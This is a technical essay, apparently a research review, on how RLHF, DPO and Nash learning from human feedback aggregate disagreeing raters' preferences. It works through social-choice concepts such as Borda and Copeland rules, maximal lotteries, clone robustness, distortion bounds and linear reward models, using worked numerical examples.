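| Five raters, three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same raters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three raters with cyclic preferences | One colour (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first population, standard RLHF chose the colour with the most wins, as the Borda theorem predicts, and self-play chose the majority's favourite. The two rules give the same result without green.

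In the third population, one rater ranks the colours red, green, blue; another ranks them green, blue, red; and the last ranks them blue, red, green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. All three colours have the same expected number of wins. Chance differences in the sample then give one colour a slightly higher score, and with strong training the model answers only with that colour.

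The two methods differed in more than their aggregation rule. The self-play model got exact vote shares from a table built from the data, while the RLHF model relied on a fitted reward model. Self-play ran for 30 passes instead of 4, and the researchers made a tenth of each batch an even mix of the three colours so that none could disappear. Neither method penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. These differences probably don't explain the results, because each model converged to the result that theory predicts for its rule. But the raters never made mistakes and there were only three possible answers, so the experiment tests the theory but is little evidence of how the methods perform on real text.

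For real text, *Jackpot!* cites two earlier summarization studies in which models trained on head-to-head comparisons beat RLHF baselines. Both studies used a language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, so the wins are evidence of better summaries by PaLM 2's standard. They don't show whose preferences prevail when people disagree.

### When an irrelevant option matters

The switch from blue to red when green is added violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. None of the five raters changed their mind about red and blue, but adding green gives red five extra wins and blue only three, which is enough to reverse the result.

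RLHF does satisfy another condition with the same name. R. Duncan Luce's version, from 1959, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available, and the Bradley-Terry model builds this in. This can be a defect when two options mean nearly the same thing. Suppose half of people answer "cat" and half answer "dog", and we then add "feline" as a third option. "Cat" and "feline" should share the first half, leaving "dog" with the other. But Luce's condition keeps "cat" and "dog" equal, so if "feline" is as popular as "cat", "dog" falls to a third.

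Self-play gave the same answer with and without green, which *Jackpot!* presents as evidence that the majority method satisfies the first condition. But in the cyclic population, removing green should change the answer. Without green, two of the three raters prefer blue to red, so the majority method should always answer blue. With green, it answers blue and red equally often. The researchers didn't run this comparison, but the result follows from the rankings.

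Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no deterministic rule can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt applied these conditions to preferences over probability mixtures of options. They showed that if those preferences satisfy certain technical assumptions, exactly one rule meets all the conditions, and self-play approximates that rule. Independence in this setting guarantees less than its name suggests, since blue's share can still depend on whether green is available.

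### A game between two models

The rule is the maximal lottery. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn first studied it in depth in 1984. It starts from the margin matrix, which records how many more raters prefer the row's response to the column's than the other way round. For the five raters:

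| | Against 0 | Against 0.5 | Against 0.8 | Sum of row | Worst entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −6 | −5 |

Counting wins means adding up each row, which puts 0.5 first. The maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick. The first player scores the margin of their response over the opponent's, and the second player loses the same amount. Players may also pick at random, giving each response a probability. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities that does best against the strongest possible opponent.

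A player who always picks 0 never scores below zero. A player who sometimes picks 0.5 or 0.8 loses on average to an opponent who always picks 0. The lottery therefore puts all its probability on 0. The same argument applies to any Condorcet winner.

With cyclic preferences the game becomes rock-paper-scissors. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so equal margins give each response a third. Suppose two of five raters rank the colours blue, red, green, two rank them green, blue, red, and one ranks them red, green, blue. Blue beats red by a margin of 3, while red beats green and green beats blue by 1 each. The lottery gives green 60%, and blue and red 20% each. Blue's large win over red raises green's probability because green beats blue. Counting pairwise wins across raters would instead put blue first, with six to green's five.

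The probabilities are therefore not shares of public support. However, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that almost all preferences have only one maximal lottery, and that linear programming finds it efficiently.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this game to language models. Two models each answer a prompt, a rater (or a model trained to predict raters) picks the better answer, and the goal of training is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. *Jackpot!* proves that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery. With n raters, the share who prefer one response to another is 1/2 + margin/(2n), so the strategy with the best worst-case share also has the best worst-case margin. This formula counts an indifferent rater as half a vote for each response,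 which is what happens on average if indifferent raters pick at random.

The self-play algorithm in the experiment has the model generate several answers and rewards each one by its average win rate against the others. That reward is a Borda score, but the answers being compared come from the current model, so the comparison pool changes as the model learns.

A method that rewards wins can end at blue, the majority's favourite. If g is the share of the model's answers that are green, blue's average win rate minus red's is 0.1 − 0.5g. When the three colours are equally common, red has the higher win rate, so training at first favours red. Training also makes green rarer, because green loses most of its comparisons. Once green falls below 20% of answers, blue has the higher win rate and keeps it.

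Self-play also gives the model a rival, which was missing from the comparison between RLHF and Downs's two candidates. If the rival can beat the model three to two, training pushes the model to change, just as a candidate who can be beaten has a reason to change position.

### On a line: the median, if raters are decisive

On a line, the maximal lottery picks the response nearest to the median rater, because Black's theorem makes that response the Condorcet winner. It picks 0 from the three available responses, or 0.1 if the model can produce any position. Adding or removing other responses doesn't change the choice as long as the one nearest to the median remains available, whereas the win count can change with every addition.

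But this assumes that raters always choose the nearer response. As an illustration, suppose again that utility falls with the square of distance and that choices follow the logistic function with decisiveness η. The share of choices that favour 0 over 0.5 is then

0.6 × σ(0.15η) + 0.4 × σ(−0.35η)

The first term is for the three raters at 0.1 and the second for the two at 0.6, who have more at stake and therefore choose more reliably. The total stays below one half until η reaches about 9.8, where the raters at 0.1 choose 0 about 81% of the time and the raters at 0.6 choose 0.5 about 97% of the time. At lower values of η, most recorded choices favour 0.5 even though most raters prefer 0, so Nash learning would pick 0.5.

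When raters are very indecisive, the majority method converges to the mean, for the same reason that win counting does. A majority of choices reflects what a majority of raters prefer only if all raters choose about equally reliably.

### In two or more dimensions

Suppose answers vary in tone and in number of warnings, and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal. The ideals of three raters, A, B and C, form a triangle with sides of length 1. Three responses lie a third of the way along the sides: x from A to B, y from B to C, and z from C to A. Rater A's ideal is 0.33 from x, 0.67 from z and 0.88 from y, so A ranks them x, z, y. By symmetry, B ranks them y, x, z and C ranks them z, y, x. Two raters prefer y to x, two prefer z to y, and two prefer x to z. No response beats both of the others by majority, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

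Usually, every position can be beaten by some other position in a majority vote. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a position is unbeatable only if the raters who aren't at that position pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Moving one rater slightly is usually enough to break this symmetry. In 1976, Richard McKelvey showed that when no unbeatable position exists, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other, even one far from all the raters. Hu and Bailey (2024) describe the set of unbeatable positions as almost always empty in two or more dimensions.

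*Jackpot!* acknowledges that a single text is unlikely to beat every other possible text, and suggests aiming for the Smith set instead. This is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If the task is to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries. But McKelvey's result makes this a weak guarantee, because if a chain of majority votes can lead from any response to any other, the Smith set contains every response.

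The maximal lottery gives a stronger guarantee, since no response can beat it on average. One measure of this is metric distortion, which compares the raters' total distance to the chosen response with their total distance to the best one, in the worst case that fits the votes. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) proves that the maximal lottery's expected total is at most 3 times the best possible. It cites an earlier theorem showing that no rule based only on pairwise vote shares can guarantee a lower ratio. For the five raters, the ratio is only 1.07, because the total distance is 1.5 for the response at 0 and 1.4 for the response at 0.5.

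This limit applies to an average, which can hide a few bad answers, but chatbot users see one answer at a time. Spatial theorists measure how central a single position is using the yolk, the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane (in two dimensions, every line with at least half of the raters on each side, counting those on the line). If the yolk has radius r, a response can beat another only if it is at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre. The centre itself therefore beats every response more than 2r away. A response more than 4r away can beat only responses that are more than 2r away, so the centre beats both that response and everything it beats. Theorists say that the centre "covers" the distant response. This gives McKelvey's 1986 result that all uncovered positions lie within 4r of the centre.

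This applies only to a variant of the maximal lottery that ignores the size of majorities and gives covered responses no probability. Nash learning uses the actual margins, so a covered response can get some probability if it beats one of its rivals by enough. The 4r limit also assumes that a response at the yolk's centre is available.

Hu and Bailey cite results that the yolk shrinks toward a point as the number of voters grows, but whether it does depends on how the voters are spread out. If three equal camps sit at the corners of a triangle, the yolk stays about as large as the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, however many raters join each camp. Majority methods should therefore settle near a centre when opinions cluster around one, and mix several answers when raters form distinct camps.

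### Keeping only the majority's label

The second way to follow the majority keeps the reward model. Several raters judge each pair of responses, and the developers record only which response got more votes. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the reward model's fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

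The proof for the win count still applies with one change. Fitting still matches each response's predicted wins to its recorded wins, but each pair now contributes 1 or 0 instead of a share such as 0.6. For the five raters, the response at 0 wins two contests, the one at 0.5 wins one and the one at 0.8 wins none. Changing the labels alone therefore moves the reward model's top-ranked response from 0.5 to 0. Any Condorcet winner ranks first because it wins all its contests, so on a line the predicted winner is again the response nearest to the median rater.

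In a cycle of three, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same score. Reinforcement learning then leaves the model producing the three responses in the same proportions as when it started. Nash learning would replace those proportions with those of the maximal lottery.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF may already respect majorities. Usually only one person labels each comparison, so the recorded share of raters who prefer a given response is either 1 or 0. They prove that in this case a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the top score. The theorem is correct, but each "majority" in it is a single rater.

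Suppose that for each of the three pairs, one of the five raters is drawn at random to label it, and the same rater can be drawn more than once. The response at 0 wins both its contests 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The response at 0.5 always beats 0.8 and beats 0 40% of the time, so it comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle. The response at 0, which three of the five raters prefer to each of the others, is therefore slightly less likely to come first than the response at 0.5. Over many similar prompts, the labels average out to the raters' shares, and a reward model that generalizes across the prompts again ranks responses by their wins. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and advise developers who collect several labels per pair to switch to majority labels.

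Small panels have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 60% of a large population prefers A to B and five randomly chosen people label the pair. Their majority picks B 32% of the time, or 48% of the time if the population splits 51 to 49. Over many pairs with a 60% split, the preferred option gets 68% of the majority labels, so in practice majority labels from small panels produce something between a win count and the Copeland rule.

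Published accounts conflict on how common majority labels are. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments reduce raters' votes to a majority label before fitting, treating the rest as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise describe reward models as trained to predict the majority label. But Xiao and colleagues say that one rater per comparison is the norm, since a second would double the cost. They cite the GPT-4 technical report and OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, in which each labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. Both practices could be common in different datasets. Most of the documents behind these accounts date from 2020 to 2024, so they are poor evidence of how companies label comparisons for 2026 models.

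### When 51% counts as much as 99%

Majority labels don't record the size of each majority. Suppose A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, while B beats C by 99 to 1. The Copeland rule ranks A first because A beats both others. The win count ranks B far ahead, with an average share of 74% against A's 51%. Nash learning also picks A, because A is the Condorcet winner. The size of majorities affects its result only when there is no Condorcet winner.

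The lost information also affects how strongly training favours the winning response. In the earlier example with two responses, training on individual votes at a strength of 1 turned a 60 to 40 split into a 60 to 40 mix of answers. With majority labels, the more popular response wins every recorded comparison, so its lead in score grows without limit unless fitting penalises large scores or stops early. The minority's answer can then disappear even at that low training strength.

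Xiao and colleagues consider this unfair to the minority. They propose that, where possible, the ratio between two responses' probabilities should match the ratio of their votes, so that a 60 to 40 split produces a 60 to 40 mix of answers. They prove that such a mix exists only if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. The five raters' choices don't, since all five prefer 0.5 to 0.8 but split over both of the other pairs. Nash learning isn't proportional either, since with two responses it gives all the probability to the one with 60% of the votes.

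An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose keeping the individual votes and changing the formula that the reward model minimizes. Let d be the score lead of the first response over the second, and let y be +1 if the rater picked the first and −1 otherwise. Their two losses are

Soft Kemeny: σ(−yd/τ)

Soft Copeland: −y × tanh[k(σ(d/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)d²

where τ and k control how sharply the curves rise and λ keeps the scores finite. When τ is very small, the first loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the rater and close to 1 if they don't. The total then counts disagreements, and the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the one that a rule named after John Kemeny selects. For the five raters, the ranking 0, 0.5, 0.8 contradicts 4 of the 15 individual judgments, and the win count's ranking of 0.5, 0, 0.8 contradicts 5. Kemeny's rule therefore agrees with the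 majority on the top response while still using the size of each majority.

The second loss is harder to justify as a version of Copeland. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the best-fitting lead favours the majority's choice, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss also does this when it has only one pair to fit. With several pairs, the ranking depends on how the loss trades them off. If we make the curve very sharp and λ very small, each pair adds or subtracts its vote margin, depending on whether the scores agree with the majority. Minimizing that total again gives Kemeny's ranking. Their theorem about the limit shows that the learned ranking can be converted into Copeland-style counts, but it does not establish whether the loss selects the Copeland ranking.

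The losses were tested on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score fitted for each alternative and no language model. The ordinary loss missed the Copeland winner when preferences were cyclic or nearly tied. Soft Copeland found it when there was a stable majority but was sensitive to near-ties. In a second test, each comparison came from one of several hidden contexts with different preferences. The ordinary loss often ranked another alternative above the Condorcet winner, but Soft Kemeny never did.

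These tests support the claim that the loss determines the aggregation rule, but they avoid the difficulties of training a large network. Soft Kemeny's curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a reward model that is confidently wrong about a pair gets almost no correction, whereas the ordinary loss keeps correcting it. An and colleagues note that neither Copeland nor Kemeny satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

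### Majorities made of unstable answers

All these methods take the recorded majority as given, but it can be fragile. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered inconsistent raters out of PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100, and this reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. These are ratings of single prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about majority votes between two responses.

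Given enough raters, random answers alone wouldn't reverse a majority. If a fifth of raters flip a coin, a 60 to 40 split becomes 58 to 42. A reversal requires errors that lean one way, and Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean. The more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, so removing inconsistent raters raised the ratings.

Part of this could come from the way they measured consistency. They counted a rater as inconsistent when two similar prompts got scores at least 15 points apart. A rater who gives almost everything a very high score would rarely count as inconsistent by that standard.

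Still, the inconsistency was widespread. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of the pairs of similar items they had rated, compared with 37% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

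Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to identical text. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. Adding more raters of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the majority judgment, but that judgment would be no more meaningful.

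Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Developers also can't easily screen raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. The cheapest check the researchers recommend is to show each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember the first answer.

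## How the compared responses and the starting model move the result

Two developers who use the same consistent raters and the same aggregation rule can still end up with different models. The outcome also depends on which responses the raters compared, which model the training started from, and what shapes the reward function can take.

### Copies of the same answer

A language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can easily merge exact copies before training, but that paraphrases, reordered explanations and slightly longer versions are harder to catch. The number of versions of an answer in the comparison pool depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered responses as on what people want.

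That number matters because a Borda score is an average over the pool. Suppose the pool contains the usual responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8, plus three rewordings of the one at 0.5. The five raters care only about the amount of warnings, so they split evenly between two versions of the same answer. Each response now faces five others, and five raters judge each pair, so each response is in 25 comparisons.

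| Response | Wins in the original pool | Wins with three rewordings of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| 0.5 (each version) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 14.5 of 25 (58%) |
| 0.8 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The response at 0 still gets three out of five votes against every opponent. Each version of the response at 0.5 gets all five votes against 0.8 and two against 0, but only 7.5 out of 15 against the other three versions. Adding copies of the response at 0.5, which had been winning, therefore moves the response at 0 into first place, although no rater changed their mind.

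For these raters, the winner depends on how much of the pool the response at 0.8 makes up. The response at 0.5 gets two more wins than the response at 0 when each is compared with 0.8, but half a win fewer when each is compared with any version of 0 or 0.5, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The two effects balance when 0.8 makes up 20% of the pool. If three copies of either leading response are added, the share of 0.8 drops to one in six, and the response at 0 wins. Removing green from the three-colour experiment was the extreme case, with a share of zero.

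### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to near-duplicate responses. They define a method as robust if, when a new response is added that is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same score and the scores of all the existing responses barely change.

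Their remedy gives each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. A response with many near-duplicates has to share its region with them, so each gets a small weight. The fitting procedure then minimizes

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where p(x, y) is again the share of choices that favour x over y, and λ keeps the scores finite. The resulting scores rank responses by their weighted win rates, in which each opponent counts according to its weight.

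On the line from 0 to 1, the responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 have weights of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. Their weighted win rates are 57.5%, 65% and 27.5%, so the response at 0.5 comes first. If the developers add three rewordings of it, the four versions share the weight of 0.40, so the win rates and the winner stay the same.

Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of what the ordinary loss would be if the pool contained every possible response. The earlier derivation showed that win counting leads to the median rater when the pool is evenly spread. The weighted loss should therefore also lead to roughly the median, even when the actual pool is lopsided, if raters are decisive and the space of responses extends well beyond them on both sides.

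The developers still have to choose the space and the distance measure. If they end the line at 0.8 because they think nobody would write a more cautious answer, the weight of the response at 0.8 falls to about 0.19, and the response at 0 wins by 56.9% to 56.3%. For real text, Procaccia and colleagues measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's content. Their guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change gradually with this distance. Adding the word "not" could break that assumption by reversing an answer's meaning while barely changing its embedding. Halpern and colleagues say the method replaces the problem of detecting duplicates with the problem of specifying when two responses count as close.

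Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers built one dataset with extra near-duplicate descriptions and one without, and trained neural reward models on each. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward without the duplicates, and descriptions about art did with them. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics hardly changed. Near-duplicates can therefore change which topic a neural reward model scores highest, but the researchers added these duplicates themselves and make no claim about how common they are in practice.

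Nash learning handles exact copies without any weighting, because they don't change the rest of the maximal lottery. But Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can change it, no matter how close they are to the original.

### The pool in direct preference optimization

Developers often skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO treats the rise or fall in a response's probability since the start of training as its score, and fits those scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with plenty of data, these scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. DPO's ideal solution therefore depends on how the developers sampled the compared responses, even if they collect more data in the same way.

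A numerical example in that paper has two equally common types of rater and three responses. Type A values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and type B values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5 against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. DPO favours the second response when the third makes up 2% of the pool and the other two are equally common, but it favours the first if the third's share rises to 4%.

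The switch is so sensitive because the two leading responses are almost tied, with the second beating the first in 50.2% of comparisons. But the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, and the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. Once the third response exceeds about 3.7% of the pool, the first therefore ranks above the second. When all three responses are equally common, halving the raters' decisiveness puts the second back on top. This fits the earlier finding that win counts follow average utility when raters are indecisive.

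The researchers also looked for the effect in survey data. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning valued each answer to a Pew Research Center question, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the pool gave each answer equal probability, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. Moving a fifth of the pool's probability between answers changed the winner. The estimates rest on an assumed model of choice, and survey answers aren't chatbot responses, but the example shows that real disagreements can be close enough for the makeup of the pool to determine the winner.

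Public rankings of language models have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to their votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its choice of pairs can affect the ranking.

### The tie to the starting model

The second cause is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As noted earlier, fully successful training gives each response y the probability

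π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the training strength and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take any candidate model q. Its average reward minus the penalty equals

(1/β) × [log Z − distance from q to π]

Since the distance can't be negative, the objective is highest when q equals π.

The formula implies that the odds between two responses are their starting odds multiplied by e^(β × reward gap). A response with a small reward advantage can stay rare if the starting model seldom produced it, and a response with a starting probability of zero never appears. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) likewise describes training with this penalty as reweighting responses that the starting model could already produce.

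The penalty can also reverse the effect of duplicates. In the example with four versions of the response at 0.5, the fitted reward is about 0.08 higher for the response at 0 than for the one at 0.5. But if the starting model produces all six texts equally often, it answers at 0.5 two-thirds of the time and at 0 only one-sixth of the time. After training, the model answers at 0 about 21% of the time at a training strength (β) of 1, and about 35% of the time at 10. The answer at 0 becomes more common than the one at 0.5 only when β exceeds about 18. The duplicates lower the reward of the answer at 0.5 but make the starting model more likely to produce it, and training strength determines which effect is larger.

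Developers can get a similar result without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites work showing that, under certain conditions, the answers kept this way closely follow the same formula.

### How much average utility can be lost

To measure how much utility raters can lose from these effects, Gölz and colleagues use a version of distortion based on utility instead of distance. They divide the best average utility that any model within a given distance of the starting model could achieve by the trained model's average utility, and take the worst case over all populations of raters. They prove that limiting this distance from the starting model is equivalent to penalizing it. As before, utilities run from 0 to 1, and η is the raters' decisiveness.

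| Method | Without the tie | With the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Between about η and order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best guarantee for any method, one comparison per rater | About η/2 | About η/2 |

These expressions are approximations for large η. The exact distortion for Nash learning is (η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η). If a rater comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the wrong one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility.

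Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since improved the upper limit for RLHF without the tie. They prove that the Borda rule's distortion is at most η × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), twice the figure for Nash learning, so the limit grows in proportion to η instead of η². At η = 5, it falls from 6.4 to 5.1, though the older formula is still tighter when η is below about 3.8. They also prove the new limit for the Copeland rule, which reward models follow when developers train them on majority labels, so switching to majority labels doesn't improve this guarantee.

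Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the tie because the same limit applies to its rival. The proof uses one of the straight-line bounds on win rates mentioned earlier:

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ η × [U(x)/4 − c × U(y)], with c = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

Here U is average utility. The Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. For that rival, the left side is therefore at least zero when averaged over both models' answers, so the rival's average utility is at most 1/(4c) times that of the Nash model, which is the figure above.

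RLHF has no such protection, because the reward model may get its scores mostly from comparisons with responses the language model will never produce. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three responses. The following numbers illustrate the example at η = 5.

| Response | Utility for 97% of raters | Utility for 3% of raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
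| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose C makes up 99% of the comparison pool, and A and B share the rest equally. B beats C 3.6% of the time, and A beats C 3.2% of the time. B wins slightly more often because the small minority's strong preference for B over C outweighs the majority's occasional mistakes in A's favour. B therefore gets the higher reward, even though A would beat B 71% of the time in direct comparisons, which raters rarely see.

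Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and C so rarely that training can't make it common without exceeding the permitted distance. Strong training then makes the model favor B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. At η = 10, the same construction can reduce raters' average utility by a factor of more than 300. Nash learning would make the model favor A, because it compares A directly with B.

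The loss has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, for example because developers compare certain responses only with particular others. Gölz and colleagues prove this for every level of decisiveness.

All of these figures are worst cases for populations that the researchers designed to cause trouble. The exponential result also requires a comparison pool that differs greatly from what the starting model produces. This could happen if developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers, but in the simplest version of RLHF, both responses come from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues don't know how high the distortion can go in that case, only that it can reach about η.

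### A reward with no peak

The third cause is the shape of the reward. Suppose the reward model can only represent a straight line, with reward equal to a slope s times the position x. Like the feature-based rewards of Dai and Fleisig, such a reward has no best position. It can rank the responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 only from left to right or from right to left, so the response at 0.5 can never come first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) makes this point with three evenly spaced candidates, for which a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

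Combined with the trained-model formula, a linear reward can push a model past all its raters. As an illustration, place the five raters on a scale with no natural end, such as formality. Suppose the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying that curve by e^(βsx) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at

0.2 + β × s × 0.1²

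With a slope of 10, each unit of training strength moves the mean by 0.1. A peaked reward, −50(x − 0.3)², also has a slope of 10 at the starting mean, but it is highest at 0.3, the mean of the raters' ideal points. With this reward, the trained mean is (0.2 + 0.3β)/(1 + β).

| Training strength β | Mean answer, linear reward | Mean answer, peaked reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
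| 10 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.299 |

At a training strength of 1, the linear reward happens to bring the model to the raters' mean, so a developer who stopped there might think the reward was correct. At 10, the model's mean answer is twice as far along the scale as 0.6, the ideal of the most formal raters. Even the raters who wanted more formality would prefer the starting model. With the peaked reward, stronger training brings the model's mean answer closer to 0.3 but never past it.

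In this example, the penalty slows the overshoot but doesn't stop it, because a bell curve gives every position some probability. A real starting model might never produce an answer ten standard deviations from its average, and training can't reward answers that never appear. On a scale with a limit, such as the share of warnings, answers would collect at that limit.

The direction of the overshoot depends on the data. A linear reward fitted to the five raters' comparisons of the responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 has a slope of about −1.2, so it ranks the response at 0 first, whereas freely adjustable scores rank the one at 0.5 first. If the model starts at 0.2 on the formality scale, its mean falls below 0.1, the position of the least formal raters, when β exceeds about 8.

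A neural reward model can represent a peak, but it needs comparisons on both sides of the peak to learn where it is. If every response in the pool had a formality below 0.1, all five raters would choose the more formal response in every pair. The data would then fit a reward that keeps rising with formality, and strong training could push the model past the formality the raters prefer, just as a linear reward does.

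### Overruling a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. Developers build such a reward when they freeze a language model's embedding and train only a final linear layer.

Their proof uses six responses. Three of them, A, B and C, have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy with slightly less of the first feature. The copy of C, called C′, also has a little more of the second feature. The numbers below illustrate how the proof works:

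- 60% of raters give the features weights of 1 and 4. They rank A first, then B, then C.
- 40% of raters give them weights of −1 and 0. They rank C first, then B, then A.
- C′ is at (−0.01, 0.005). Both groups value it at 0.01 and C at 0, so every rater prefers C′ to C.

A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60% to 40%. The scores that best fit these win rates are evenly spaced, about 0.27 apart. Since A, B and C are one unit apart on the first feature, a weight of 0.27 on that feature produces this spacing, and the second feature gets a weight of about zero. C′ has less of the first feature than C, so it gets a lower score. The unanimous comparison hardly affects the fit, because the features of C and C′ are so close that even a large change in the weights would barely change the gap between their scores.

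Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide range of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. In the same example, the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency. This requirement says that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit must return that ranking. Here, the 60% group's own weights produce one. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect parameter value in the original proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

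Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair and must output a linear reward will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, but accepts a response only if some linear reward can put it there without contradicting any unanimous preference. This method satisfies both requirements, provided that a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking.

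### From linear rewards to neural networks

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that even polynomial reward models, which are flexible enough to curve and have peaks, can contradict a unanimous preference. The "voters" in the paper can also be principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding toxicity. In that case, a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

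The paper's proposed remedy is to change the comparison pool. If the data cover the embedding space uniformly, many loss functions produce results consistent with unanimous preferences in the limit. No single direction of difference then dominates the fit the way the first feature did in the example from Ge and colleagues. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, majority consistency can fail even with uniform coverage.

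Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the data as given and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that makes a linear reward meet both requirements. Each response can receive its own correction to its linear score. The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a deployed reward model can use only the linear part. The researchers therefore designed a second version that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences with labels from individual raters, this version had 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. Violations therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, at least for linear rewards.

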